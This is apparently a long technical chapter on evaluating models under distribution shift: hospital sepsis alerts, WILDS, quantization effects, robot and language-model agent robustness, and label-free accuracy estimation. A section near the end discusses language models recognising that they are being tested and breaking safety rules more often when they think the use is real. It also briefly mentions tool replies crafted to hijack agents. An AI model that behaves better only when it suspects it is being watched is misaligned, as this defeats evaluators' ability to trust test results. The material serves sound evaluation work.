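|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, held up much better this time. The new version scored higher at every site than the old one, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84. But the thresholds differ so much between hospitals that one hospital can't safely copy another's. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would probably have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

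ROC-AUC also doesn't show which hospital's alerts are most reliable. MetroHealth had the highest ROC-AUC, but a larger share of Oregon's alerts were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

The last column makes the results less favourable. The model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis under those conditions. If those patients are counted as missed, the model caught at most 60% of the remaining 69.9% at Michigan, or about 42% of all cases there. A hospital that is slow to run blood tests could therefore benefit less from the model, even with identical patients.

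Wong and colleagues think patient mix explains much of the variation, since the model did better where more patients already had sepsis in the emergency department. They also warn that alerts may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own data first, so a hospital that skips this step shouldn't expect the same results.

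### WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, gave researchers a standard way to run this kind of test. They collected ten datasets, fixed which sites, periods or users belong in the training and test sets, and released software that loads the data and calculates the scores. In some of the datasets the test sites are entirely new to the model. In others the model has seen every group, and the score is its performance on the worst one. These are some of their results for ordinary training:

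| Dataset and task | Test condition | Comparison score | Score under test condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, naming animals in photos | new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17, finding tumours on slides | new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| FMoW, land use from satellite images | later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Amazon, star ratings from reviews | new users, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
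| Py150, completing code | new repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The iWildCam score is macro F1, which accounts for both missed animals and wrong identifications and gives each species equal weight. The other four scores are accuracies in per cent.

The comparison scores come from different methods. For FMoW, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included the later images and tested both models on the same data, as in the table for the three hospitals. For Amazon, the user at the 10th percentile is compared with the average user, so the 18-point gap is partly due to chance. If the model's true accuracy were 72% for every user and each user wrote 50 reviews (an illustrative number), the 10th percentile would still be about 64%.

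These gaps are also larger than a tester should expect from a typical change of site, because the researchers chose datasets where performance dropped. They left out real shifts that did little harm, such as a change of location for a model that recognises objects from a car. Only testing can show whether a particular move is harmless.

Results on WILDS have improved, though unevenly. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports 38.1 on iWildCam's new cameras, against 49.6 on the familiar ones, and 42.8% in FMoW's worst region. Most of the improvement on FMoW comes from starting with a model already trained on a huge collection of captioned images. Ordinary fine-tuning of that model reached 35.6 on iWildCam and 40.2% on FMoW, and the paper's method added about 2.5 points to each. The tests used one mid-sized model, so larger ones may do better.

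Results on Camelyon17 depend heavily on the training method. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrained the standard baseline and got 96.6% at the training hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out ones. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a page that collects published scores and may contain mistakes, lists results of up to 95.4% from 2024. Several of its entries are above 90%, some from methods that vary the training images. Differences in slide staining between hospitals may be easier to imitate this way than the new backgrounds and animals that come with a new wildlife camera.

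Repeating the same training can change a model's score at a new site. On Camelyon17, the standard deviation between training runs was 6.4 points at the held-out hospital. A supplier who retrains a model with the same code therefore needs to test it again. Each hospital's score also depends on only about ten slides, because the dataset's 455,954 image patches come from 50 slides across five hospitals.

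Tuning can be unreliable too. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found only a weak correlation between validation and test performance on iWildCam, so the model version that does best on one set of new cameras may not do best on another.

### Testing on later data

To see how a model performs as its training data get older, the tester trains it on data up to a fixed date, scores it on each later month or quarter, and plots the scores. A random split would hide any decline because the model would train on examples from the same weeks as the test. *Wild-Time* (2022) provides seven datasets for this kind of test and a procedure for models that keep learning as new data arrive.

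A falling line doesn't always mean that the model is ageing. Suppose the port trains its boat alarm on images up to the end of March, then compares it with a version that it retrains just before each quarter. The accuracies are invented:

| Test period | Original model | Retrained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | 92% | 92% | 0 points |
| July–September | 91% | 92% | 1 point |
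| October–December | 86% | 89% | 3 points |
| January–March | 84% | 88% | 4 points |

The original model loses 8 points over the year. Even the retrained model loses 4, probably because winter images are harder, so only the other 4 points come from using an old model. Retraining would recover those, while better lighting might help with the rest. The port should drop the oldest images at each retraining to keep the training set the same size, because otherwise the retrained model also benefits from extra data.

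The port can repeat the test with several training cut-off dates and average the results by the age of the model, because with only one date, an unusual winter could look like ageing. It should also mark known changes on the plot, such as a new camera or a software update. The port should make a repair if performance drops suddenly on the day of an update, and retrain the model regularly if performance declines slowly.

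Information from the test period can easily get into the training data. A developer who scales the early images using the average brightness of the whole archive has already used the later images. The supplier of a large pretrained model may also have trained it on material from the test period, so the test data should be newer than both the supplier's training cut-off and the port's.

Short test periods also miss seasonal changes. In the sepsis study, Emory's data covered only August and September 2024, so they don't include a winter flu season. MetroHealth's data covered more than a year, but the study reports only one overall score per site, so it doesn't show whether the model got worse over time.

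### How the machine changes the answer

A model can give different answers for the same file on two machines. The difference may begin before the model runs, when software decodes the file into numbers. Most JPEG photographs store colour in less detail than brightness, and programs differ in how they fill in the missing colour values and round the results. The resulting pixels usually differ only slightly, but they differ more at coloured edges.

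Resizing can do more harm. Suppose the port shrinks its frames from 3,840 pixels wide to 640, so that each new pixel replaces a six-by-six block. One program averages all 36 pixels in the block, while another averages only the four at the centre. A vertical mast two pixels wide keeps a third of its contrast with the first program. With the second, it keeps all its contrast if it crosses the centre of the block and disappears if it lies along the edge. The second program also leaves independent sensor noise three times as strong as the first does. A developer who trained a model with one program and deployed it with the other might wrongly blame the camera for any resulting errors.

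Reduced precision changes the calculations inside the model. Developers often train with 32-bit numbers (FP32), then convert the model to 16-bit numbers (FP16) or 8-bit whole numbers (INT8) to save memory and possibly time, a process called quantization. An INT8 number has only 256 possible values. If a program uses steps of 0.047 to cover values from −6 to 6, two answers with scores of 2.30 and 2.31 both round to 49 steps and become tied.

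Different chips can give different results even at the same precision because they may add numbers in a different order. FP16 can't represent 2,049, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, and adding another 1 still gives 2,048. If the chip adds the two ones first, the total is 2,050. The software may also use different methods for different batch sizes, the number of inputs that the chip processes together. An image's score can then depend slightly on how many other images are in its batch. In a language model, a tiny difference can change one word, which becomes part of the input for the next and can lead to a different reply.

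Most of these differences are too small to change an answer unless the model was almost undecided. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) found that most disagreements between original and quantized models involved inputs on which the original was uncertain. In a few cases, all with one 8-bit conversion program, the original had been very confident, so checking only uncertain inputs can miss some changed answers. The share of changed answers depends on how many inputs leave the model almost undecided, so a rate measured on one model doesn't reliably predict the rate for another.

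### Counting changed answers

An unchanged accuracy doesn't show that two versions behave alike. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites work by Dutta and colleagues in which a compressed model kept its accuracy although many answers had changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. To find such changes, the tester runs identical inputs through both versions:

1. Save several thousand files exactly as the camera produced them, including some in fog and darkness.
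2. Run them twice through the development version. Any answers that change here are background variation.
3. Run them through the deployment version on the real chip, with its own decoder, resizing and usual batch sizes.
4. Compare the pixels that reach the model, the raw scores and the final answers.
5. If too many answers change, replace one part at a time until they agree.

Suppose the port tests a model that names the type of vessel in 10,000 images, with these invented counts:

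| | Deployment version right | Deployment version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Development version right | 9,000 | 200 |
| Development version wrong | 180 | 620 |

Accuracy falls from 92.0% to 91.8%. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.4 points, so accuracy alone shows no clear change. But 200 answers went from right to wrong, and 180 went from wrong to right. If another 60 changed from one wrong answer to another, the disagreement rate is 4.4%. The tester should look at the 200 new errors, because they may all be on images of small boats in fog.

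The port should set a pass mark for changed answers as well as for accuracy. If no answers changed across 3,000 independent images, the rule of three would support a limit of about 0.1% on the rate of changed answers.

### Corruption and reduced precision together

Adding the accuracy a model loses in fog on the development computer to the accuracy it loses at INT8 on clear images may not give its loss when fog and INT8 are combined. In *CrowdCC* (October 2026), Hasan and Peng tested such combinations. They ran 26 models that count people in photographs on 2,432 test images from four datasets, with 23 corruptions at three severities, and repeated every test at FP32, FP16 and INT8. Seven of the corruptions crop, hide or move people, so they corrected the labels for those to avoid penalizing models for missing people who were no longer visible.

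They measured the mean absolute error, the average number of people by which a count is wrong, and then calculated the relative loss from corruption at each precision:

$$\mathrm{RD}=100\times\frac{E_{\text{corrupted}}-E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{clean}}}$$

If a model has the same RD at FP32 and INT8, corruption raises its error by the same percentage at both. RD at FP16 was very close to RD at FP32, with a median difference of 0.04 percentage points across 104 pairs of model and dataset. For INT8 the median difference was 1.91 points. INT8 lowered RD in 60 pairs and raised it in 44, a split that could easily be due to chance.

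In absolute terms, the losses add only roughly. The table compares the INT8 error on corrupted images with the error expected from simple addition, which is the FP32 error on corrupted images plus the change that INT8 caused on clean ones. The first three rows show unusually large departures, and the last is more typical:

| Model and dataset | Clean error, FP32 → INT8 | Corrupted error, FP32 | Expected at INT8 | Measured at INT8 |
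|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCNN, ShanghaiTech B | 18.3 → 18.2 | 41.9 | 41.8 | 52.4 |
| ZIP-Pico, JHU-Crowd++ | 76.0 → 91.4 | 85.0 | 100.4 | 95.8 |
| ZIP-Nano, ShanghaiTech A | 70.5 → 62.3 | 86.1 | 77.9 | 82.9 |
| DM-Count, UCF-QNRF | 91.5 → 91.8 | 110.0 | 110.3 | 109.5 |

The worrying case is MCNN, whose INT8 version looks fine on clean images but has an error on corrupted images a quarter higher than at FP32. Much of this increase probably comes from cropping the field of view. On that dataset, the average loss from cropping rose from 49% at FP32 to 117% at INT8, while the losses from other corruptions rose very little or fell slightly. Adding separately measured losses may be good enough for a first estimate, but the port should test its most important corruptions on the version it will deploy.

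Distant defocus caused the largest average loss, 98.75%, ahead of overexposed highlights, haze and sensor noise, but this ranking depends heavily on one dataset. The loss from defocus was 320% on ShanghaiTech B and only 22–29% on the other three datasets. Clean errors on ShanghaiTech B are typically about 8 people, so miscounting a few more produces a large percentage loss. Without that dataset, sensor noise would rank first and defocus about eighth.

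To match their simulated rain and snow to real weather, Hasan and Peng used measurements that differed between bad-weather and clear photographs: contrast and colour saturation for rain, and brightness and saturation for snow. Images can match on both measurements and still have unrealistic streaks or flakes.

INT8 didn't always save time either. On a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer used near cameras, it was slower than FP16 in 17 of 104 measurements, and in 13 of those it also used more energy. The researchers measured speed and energy on the Jetson but accuracy on an A100, a much larger data-centre chip, and the software builds a different version of the model for each. A port that installs Jetsons at the berth would still have to run its saved images on one and count the changed answers.

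## Testing agents and robots in altered environments

Suppose the port also buys a robot boat that tows drifting craft to a free berth. Scoring its decisions one at a time on stored camera images won't show how many tows it will complete, because each tow takes many decisions and each decision changes what the boat sees next. If the boat turns slightly too early, its next image shows the quay from an angle that may not appear in the stored images, so its own mistake has caused a distribution shift. The same problem affects language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model calls tools such as databases or booking systems and uses each reply to choose its next action.

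### From reliable steps to completed tasks

If a task takes $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and errors are independent and beyond repair, the chance of completing the task is $p^n$. For 20 steps at 98% this gives

$$0.98^{20}\approx 0.67,$$

so a third of the tasks fail although only one decision in fifty is wrong. With 50 steps, the completion rate falls to 36%. To complete 95% of its 20-step tasks, the boat would need a reliability of about 99.7% per step.

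The formula underestimates how many tows a boat completes if the boat can repair its errors. A boat that notices and corrects half its errors has an effective error rate of 1% per step and completes 82% of its tows. The formula also gives too low an estimate if errors cluster. If half the tows are in calm water, where the boat never errs, and half are in rough water, where it succeeds at 96% of steps, its average is still 98% per step but it completes 72% of the tows.

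The formula's estimate can also be too optimistic. If the 98% was measured on images that a skilled pilot recorded, it is weak evidence of how the model will perform when the boat is already two metres off course. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) makes a similar point about language-model agents, where a wrong reply from one tool often leads to further errors.

Testers therefore have to run whole tasks and count the completed ones. Even a completed task can include mistakes, such as a tow that scrapes two yachts before reaching the right berth. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose counting a run as successful only if the final result is right and every step was valid.

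### What a tester can alter

| What changes | Robot boat | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | drifting GPS, blurred camera | typing errors, reordered data fields |
| Actions | a rudder that turns less than commanded | a call that reaches the wrong tool |
| Dynamics | a heavier tow, a stronger current | a service that goes down |
| Delays | an image half a second old | a reply 15 seconds late |
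| Instructions | a reworded order | a vague or contradictory request |
| Tool outputs and interfaces | a wrong reply from the berth database | a wrong value, a renamed parameter |

Delays are easy to overlook because they leave every image and command intact. At 3 metres per second, a boat with a half-second delay acts on a position 1.5 metres behind its actual one. It may keep correcting an error it has already corrected, and swing from side to side.

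Testers can alter an agent's tools without changing the agent. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) places small programs between the agent and its tools, where they can delay a reply, redirect a call, change the content of a reply or force the agent to repeat a call. To make its faults realistic, *AgentRobustBench* (Rossi, Wei and Hu, 2026) bases each of its 22 changes on a documented failure. One change is based on a case where two servers offered tools with the same name, which can freeze the software connecting them to the agent. To test an agent against tool replies written to take control of it, testers need adaptive attacks instead.

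As with corrupted images, the altered task must remain possible, so the test can't block the only free berth.

### Changes before and during a run

A static change, such as a crookedly mounted camera, is in place before the run starts and stays the same throughout. A mid-run change, such as a yacht drifting into the robot's path, appears after the robot has started. Both test whether the robot can work in unfamiliar conditions, but a mid-run change also tests whether it detects that its plan no longer fits.

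*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests both with simulated robot arms that move objects on a table. It has 22 static and 20 mid-run changes, and its evaluation covers 17 policies (programs that turn images and instructions into movements) on eight tasks. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

| Policy | Unaltered | Static changes | Mid-run changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
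| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| OpenVLA | 64.6 | 33.9 | 36.4 |

Across all 17 policies, static changes lowered success by an average of 32.1 points and mid-run changes by 26.5. These averages can't be used to judge which type is harder because the two sets contain different kinds of change. Comparing static and mid-run versions of the same change is more informative. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the container that should receive the object was in a new position from the start, but only 29.2% of the time when the container moved during the run. For camera changes, it succeeded 6.3% of the time with the static version and 60.8% with the mid-run version. Testing only static or only mid-run changes would have missed one of these weaknesses.

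Altering the timing of control, for example by adding a fixed delay, was the most damaging static change. Fifteen of the 17 policies then succeeded at most 5% of the time, while LingBot-VA still succeeded 86.7% of the time.

Rewording the instruction did much less harm, but this result may make the policies look more robust than they are. Some policies made nearly the same movements when the instruction was meaningless, and still reached for an object that the testers had removed. A robot that ignores its instructions will pass any such invariance test, so testers also need a directional test, which asks the robot to do something else and checks that its behavior changes accordingly.

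Some combinations of changes reduced success far more than the same changes did separately. Policy π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time when objects and openings had a different fit, and 92.5% when objects had a new colour. If the two effects were independent, it would succeed about 65% of the time with both changes, but its actual success rate was 12.5%. That figure needs checking before anyone bases a theory on it, because all five tested policies scored between 9.2% and 12.9% in three combinations that included the altered fit. A policy that always solved one of the eight tasks and failed the rest would score 12.5%, so some of the combined scenes may have been close to impossible. Human reviewers checked 1,648 altered tasks over six rounds, but 40 tasks with 42 single changes already account for that total, so the review apparently didn't include the combinations.

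Fine-tuning on altered demonstrations of other tasks raised π0.5's average success rate across five families of change from 47.9% to 70.1%. More than two-thirds of that gain came from better performance with obstacles in the robot's path. With a moved camera, the fine-tuned policy succeeded only 20.8% of the time.

These results all come from simulation. The benchmark also leaves out mass, friction and other physical properties, so the port would have to test a heavier tow separately.

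### Physical changes and delays in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Robust methods prepare it for altered conditions, such as by varying gravity during training or adding an opponent that disturbs the controller. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated standard and robust methods under 273 altered conditions. The main comparison tested 14 robust and 6 standard methods under 220 of them, in simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and driving. For the walking robots, the four severity levels changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in either direction.

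On a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task, the robust methods led by 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups got worse as severity rose. Part of the lead may come from the training set-up. Two robust methods trained for about 5 million steps, while the standard method they build on trained for 2 million. Another robust method trained its walking robots on variations of up to 10%, the same range as the mildest test.

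A method's stated purpose also poorly predicted which disturbances it would withstand. Among the continuously learning methods, one designed for disturbed observations also performed best on disturbed actions. A buyer should therefore test the changes in the operating profile even if the supplier has trained for them.

Chen and colleagues also tested their strongest methods with all the changes combined, and the scores dropped below half of normal. A simulated one-legged robot lost about two-thirds of its score when its commands arrived 8 to 16 milliseconds late, because it fell over. The port's boat won't fall over, so it can probably tolerate longer delays, but the port would need to measure how long.

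A robot can also complete its task while behaving unsafely. Under altered conditions, two methods each opened a drawer with a 99.6% success rate, but one kept the robot's joints within the allowed strain in 84% of runs and the other in none. The port should therefore set separate pass marks for completed tows and collisions.

### Re-splitting recorded driving data

A tester without a simulator can still hold out unusual cases from recorded data. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, did this with about 45,000 driving scenes from Waymo, the self-driving car company. They described every scene by one property, held out about 15% of the scenes at an extreme, and trained models on the rest to predict where road users would go next. The table shows how much worse four established models and a simple baseline did, on average, on the held-out scenes than on validation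 scenes like those in training:

| Held-out scenes | Error in final position | Predicted collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Many irrelevant road users, removed for the test | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| High safety relevance | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Distinct road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

A predicted collision means that a predicted path came within 0.25 metres of another road user's recorded path. Of the three deliberate splits, the safety-relevant scenes had the smallest rise in position error but the only rise in predicted collisions, so measuring position error alone would have missed the danger. The large fall in predicted collisions in the second row may not mean the predictions were safer, since removing road users probably leaves fewer to hit.

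Navarro and colleagues score each model on quality and stability. Quality compares the model's errors with those of the baseline, whose only input is the car's own past path. Stability compares the model's errors with its own errors under a random split. The baseline is the most stable of the five models when averaged over the three deliberate splits, but its final positions are off by 8 to 13 metres in the held-out scenes, compared with less than 3 metres for the best model. A stability score is therefore useful only alongside the actual errors.

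The held-out scenes may also be harder even for a model trained on similar scenes, and each model was trained only once per split. More importantly, these models only make predictions. The recorded cars never react to them, so an early error can't change the later inputs. The method is good for finding weak predictors before a full driving test, but it can't replace that test.

### Language-model agents with faulty tools

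Agents notice faults much more often when a tool returns an error message than when it returns a plausible wrong answer. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 tasks with simulated services such as travel booking and trading, in 1,920 trials. Most trials included one fault, after which the tools worked normally again. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of those with a silently altered value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without an introduced fault. If they raised false alarms at the same rate in the silent-fault trials, they detected only about 44% of the silent faults.

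Models that reasoned at length had a fault detection rate 9.3 points lower than their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning models changed their plans more often but recovered about equally well. Asking the agents to check every result didn't improve detection.

The study also shows why a fault test needs repeated fault-free runs. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if the services ended in the same state as in the model's own fault-free run. But two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time, so a match rate of 60% after a fault is little evidence of harm. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. The comparison leaves out what the agent told the user, so an agent that reported a wrong bank balance could still count as recovered.

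Recovery also depends on what the agent can find out later. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that this may differ between two runs with the same fault and outcome. If a database gives the port's agent the wrong berth, later calls might reveal the mistake before the tug leaves, only after it has left, or never. Testers should record which of these happened, because an agent can't correct an error if nothing in its environment contradicts it.

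Wang and colleagues tested 24 models with faulty tools and with difficult users, who gave vague or contradictory instructions. These are scores out of 100 on tasks with tools and a simulated user:

| Model | Unaltered | Faulty tools | Difficult users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, with reasoning | 87 | 56 | 78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 61 | 72 |
| o3 | 70 | 57 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56 | 30 | 50 |

Qwen3-Max leads on unaltered tasks but falls behind GPT-5.2 and o3 when tools are faulty. The size of the drops is a poor guide to how much performance would fall in ordinary use, because the researchers tuned the faults to do as much damage as possible to a reference agent while leaving the tasks solvable. Random failures can do much less harm. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a Claude model's success rate stayed at 40–45% even when tools failed with 40% probability, although a Llama model's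 fell from 20% to 8%.

### Repeated runs

An agent may succeed at a task on Monday and fail at the same task on Tuesday, so one run per task isn't enough. If a task succeeds with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chances over $k$ runs are

$$P(\text{at least one succeeds})=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad P(\text{all succeed})=p^k.$$

Researchers usually call these pass@k and pass^k. With $p$ = 80% and five runs, pass@k is 99.97% and pass^k is 33%. Pass@k is the right measure when someone can check the results and keep a good one, as with code that has reliable tests. Pass^k suits the port, because a tug that goes to the wrong berth has already wasted time.

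The tester should calculate these figures for each task and then average them, because the overall success rate doesn't determine them. Suppose an agent always completes 60% of its tasks and completes the other 40% half the time. Its average is also 80%, but the chance that all five runs succeed, averaged over tasks, is 61%. If a task has $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the usual estimate of the chance that $k$ runs all succeed is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate for five runs is 22%. Raising 80% to the fifth power gives 33%, but this method tends to overestimate because the 80% is itself an estimate.

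*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency by averaging $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so an agent that always fails every task has perfect consistency. Reliability, as the paper defines it, also includes robustness and how well an agent's confidence matches its results. Across the 15 models tested, recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

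### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Simulated tasks often contain clues, such as invented company names or an inbox with only three messages. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent breaks a safety rule in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 60% of test runs and 5% of real ones, it will break the rule in 2.6% of test runs and 4.8% of real ones, and more test runs won't correct this difference.

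*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to classify them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a ROC-AUC of 0.83, against 0.92 for a human comparison group. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary chats. But the researchers asked the question directly, so the result doesn't show how often a model would consider it unprompted during a task, or whether it would then act differently.

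Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model commented, unprompted, on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The rate at which it recognizes tests may differ, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down and can also mistake real use for a test. The audit also used unusual scenarios, so the figure may not apply to routine work such as assigning berths. Both sources concern models from 2025, and newer ones may be better at spotting tests.

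The port can test for this effect by running each task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one built from real messages, database entries and tool faults. If the agent is more careful in the first version, its scores on artificial tasks are probably too high. If the results are the same, the agent may still have recognised both versions as tests.

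## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled field data

The port's cameras might record 50,000 images in one week. At 20 seconds per image, one person would need about seven weeks to mark which ones contain a boat. Testing on held-out sites also requires such labels. Several methods instead estimate accuracy from the unlabelled field images, the model's outputs and a set of reference images, which are older labelled images that the model did not train on.

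### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose, with invented numbers, that boats appear in 20% of the reference images. The alarm goes off for 90% of images with a boat and 20% of images without one, so it is right 82% of the time and goes off for 34% of all images. At the berth it goes off for 55%. The port could explain the increase in at least three ways:

| What changed | Images with a boat | Accuracy |
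|---|---|---|
| More boats arrive, but boats and empty water look the same as before | 50% | 85% |
| More images look like those that set off the alarm, and such images contain a boat as often as before | 30% | 73% |
| A new buoy sets off the alarm, and nothing else has changed | 20% | 61% |

The alarm rate is 55% in every row, so we can't use it to tell which accuracy is right. Someone who looked at the images might notice the buoy, but that would mean labelling the data.

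*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result. Even a tester who knew the full distribution of the labelled data and of the field images could not work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy without an assumption that fixes how likely each label is for a given image. The first row of the table is an example of label shift, where classes become more or less common but each class looks the same. The second row is an example of covariate shift, where the mix of images changes but a given image is as likely to contain a boat as before. The paper also shows that a method that is correct under one of these assumptions can be wrong under the other.

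### Importance weighting

Importance weighting usually assumes covariate shift. It gives each reference image a weight, which is larger if similar images are more common in the field:

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{field}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)},\qquad \hat A=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,\mathbb 1[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

The estimate $\hat A$ is the weighted share of correct answers, where $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the model is right and 0 otherwise. Testers have no formula for the probability of a whole photograph, so they often train a second classifier to tell reference images from field images. If this classifier trains on equal numbers of each and gives an image a probability $q$ of coming from the field, the image's weight is $q/(1-q)$, so an image with $q = 0.8$ has a weight of 4.

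The method fails if the field contains conditions that the reference images lack, because weighting cannot replace missing examples. It also works poorly when a condition is common in the field but rare in the reference images. If 10 of 1,000 reference images show fog but half of the field images do, each foggy reference image gets a weight of 50, and the weighted set gives an estimate about as precise as one from 40 equally weighted images.

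A sensor fault can also violate the assumption. If a dirty lens makes boats look like patches of haze, the method gives more weight to old images of haze, most of which contained no boat. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most research on performance estimation makes strong assumptions about where a change comes from. The paper studies cases where the population and the data quality change together.

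### Average and thresholded confidence

Most classifiers give each possible answer a probability, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the field images. This estimate is right if the model is calibrated on those images, meaning, for example, that answers with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Neural networks are often overconfident, as General Simpson's target recogniser was.

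Temperature scaling reduces overconfidence by dividing the model's raw scores by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities. If two answers have raw scores of 4 and 0, setting $T$ = 2 lowers the model's confidence in the first from 98% to 88%. The tester chooses $T$ on the reference images, so it may not suit the field data. On ImageNet with simulated corruptions, Garg and colleagues found that average confidence differed from true accuracy by a mean of 24.6 percentage points without temperature scaling and 8.5 with it.

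A related method, difference of confidences, subtracts the drop in average confidence from the reference accuracy. If accuracy was 90% and confidence falls from 95% to 88%, the estimated field accuracy is 83%. The method corrects for constant overconfidence, but not for overconfidence that grows in the field.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts low-confidence answers instead of averaging. With invented figures, it works as follows:

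1. Measure the model's error rate on the reference images, say 10%.
2. Set the threshold at the tenth percentile of confidence, so that 10% of the reference images fall below it. With 1,000 images, it lies between the 100th and 101st least confident.
3. Count the share of field images below the same threshold. If it is 22%, the estimated error rate is 22% and the estimated accuracy is 78%.

The model may get some images below the threshold right and some above it wrong. At the chosen threshold, these two groups are the same size, so they cancel out in the accuracy estimate. ATC assumes that they also cancel out in the field.

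This assumption fails when the model is confidently wrong about something new. If kayaks start to appear in 10% of the images and the model classifies them as waves with high confidence, its error rate rises but the share of images below the confidence threshold may not. Garg and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested models on new subtypes of familiar classes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that confidence-based methods also tended to underestimate the error rate of radar detectors in changed environments. Its method instead compares the distribution of the detector's outputs with that of the training labels.

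### Agreement between models

Two copies of a model, trained on the same data from different random starting points, make somewhat different errors. One method estimates the error rate as the share of field images on which the two copies disagree.

A tester can estimate a model's error rate without labels by measuring how often two trained copies of it disagree. On a yes-or-no task where both copies have the same error rate, this estimate is exactly right when they share half of their errors. For example, if each copy is wrong on 20% of the images and half of each copy's errors are shared, the copies disagree on 20%. If 90% are shared, they disagree on only 4%, so the tester would estimate an accuracy of 96% when the true figure is 80%. Copies of one model often share errors because they learned from the same images. For instance, both may miss kayaks if the training set contained none.

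### The linear relation between familiar and shifted accuracy

Another approach uses a pattern across many models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy on shifted data too, and that the relation was strong across designs, training-set sizes and training times. They found it on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on the satellite and wildlife images in WILDS. The models lie close to a straight line once each accuracy is converted with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse normal function used earlier for smoothing certificates:

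$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{familiar}})+b$$

For example, if the slope $a$ were 1 and the intercept $b$ were −0.6, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data would reach about 75% on shifted data, and one with 95% would reach about 85%.

To fit this line directly, the tester needs labelled field data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when the accuracy of neural networks follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree usually follows a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. The tester can therefore measure agreement between several models on both datasets, fit the line to those rates without labels, and use it to convert a model's reference accuracy into a field estimate. If the agreement rates don't lie on a line, the tester shouldn't use the method.

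Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations between familiar and shifted accuracy for some simulated corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for the tumour slides in Camelyon17. A strong correlation over all images can also hide groups of images on which the relation fails. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation over all the images was 0.86. They then searched for images on which the relation was reversed, and found a set of 55,000 with a correlation of −0.60.

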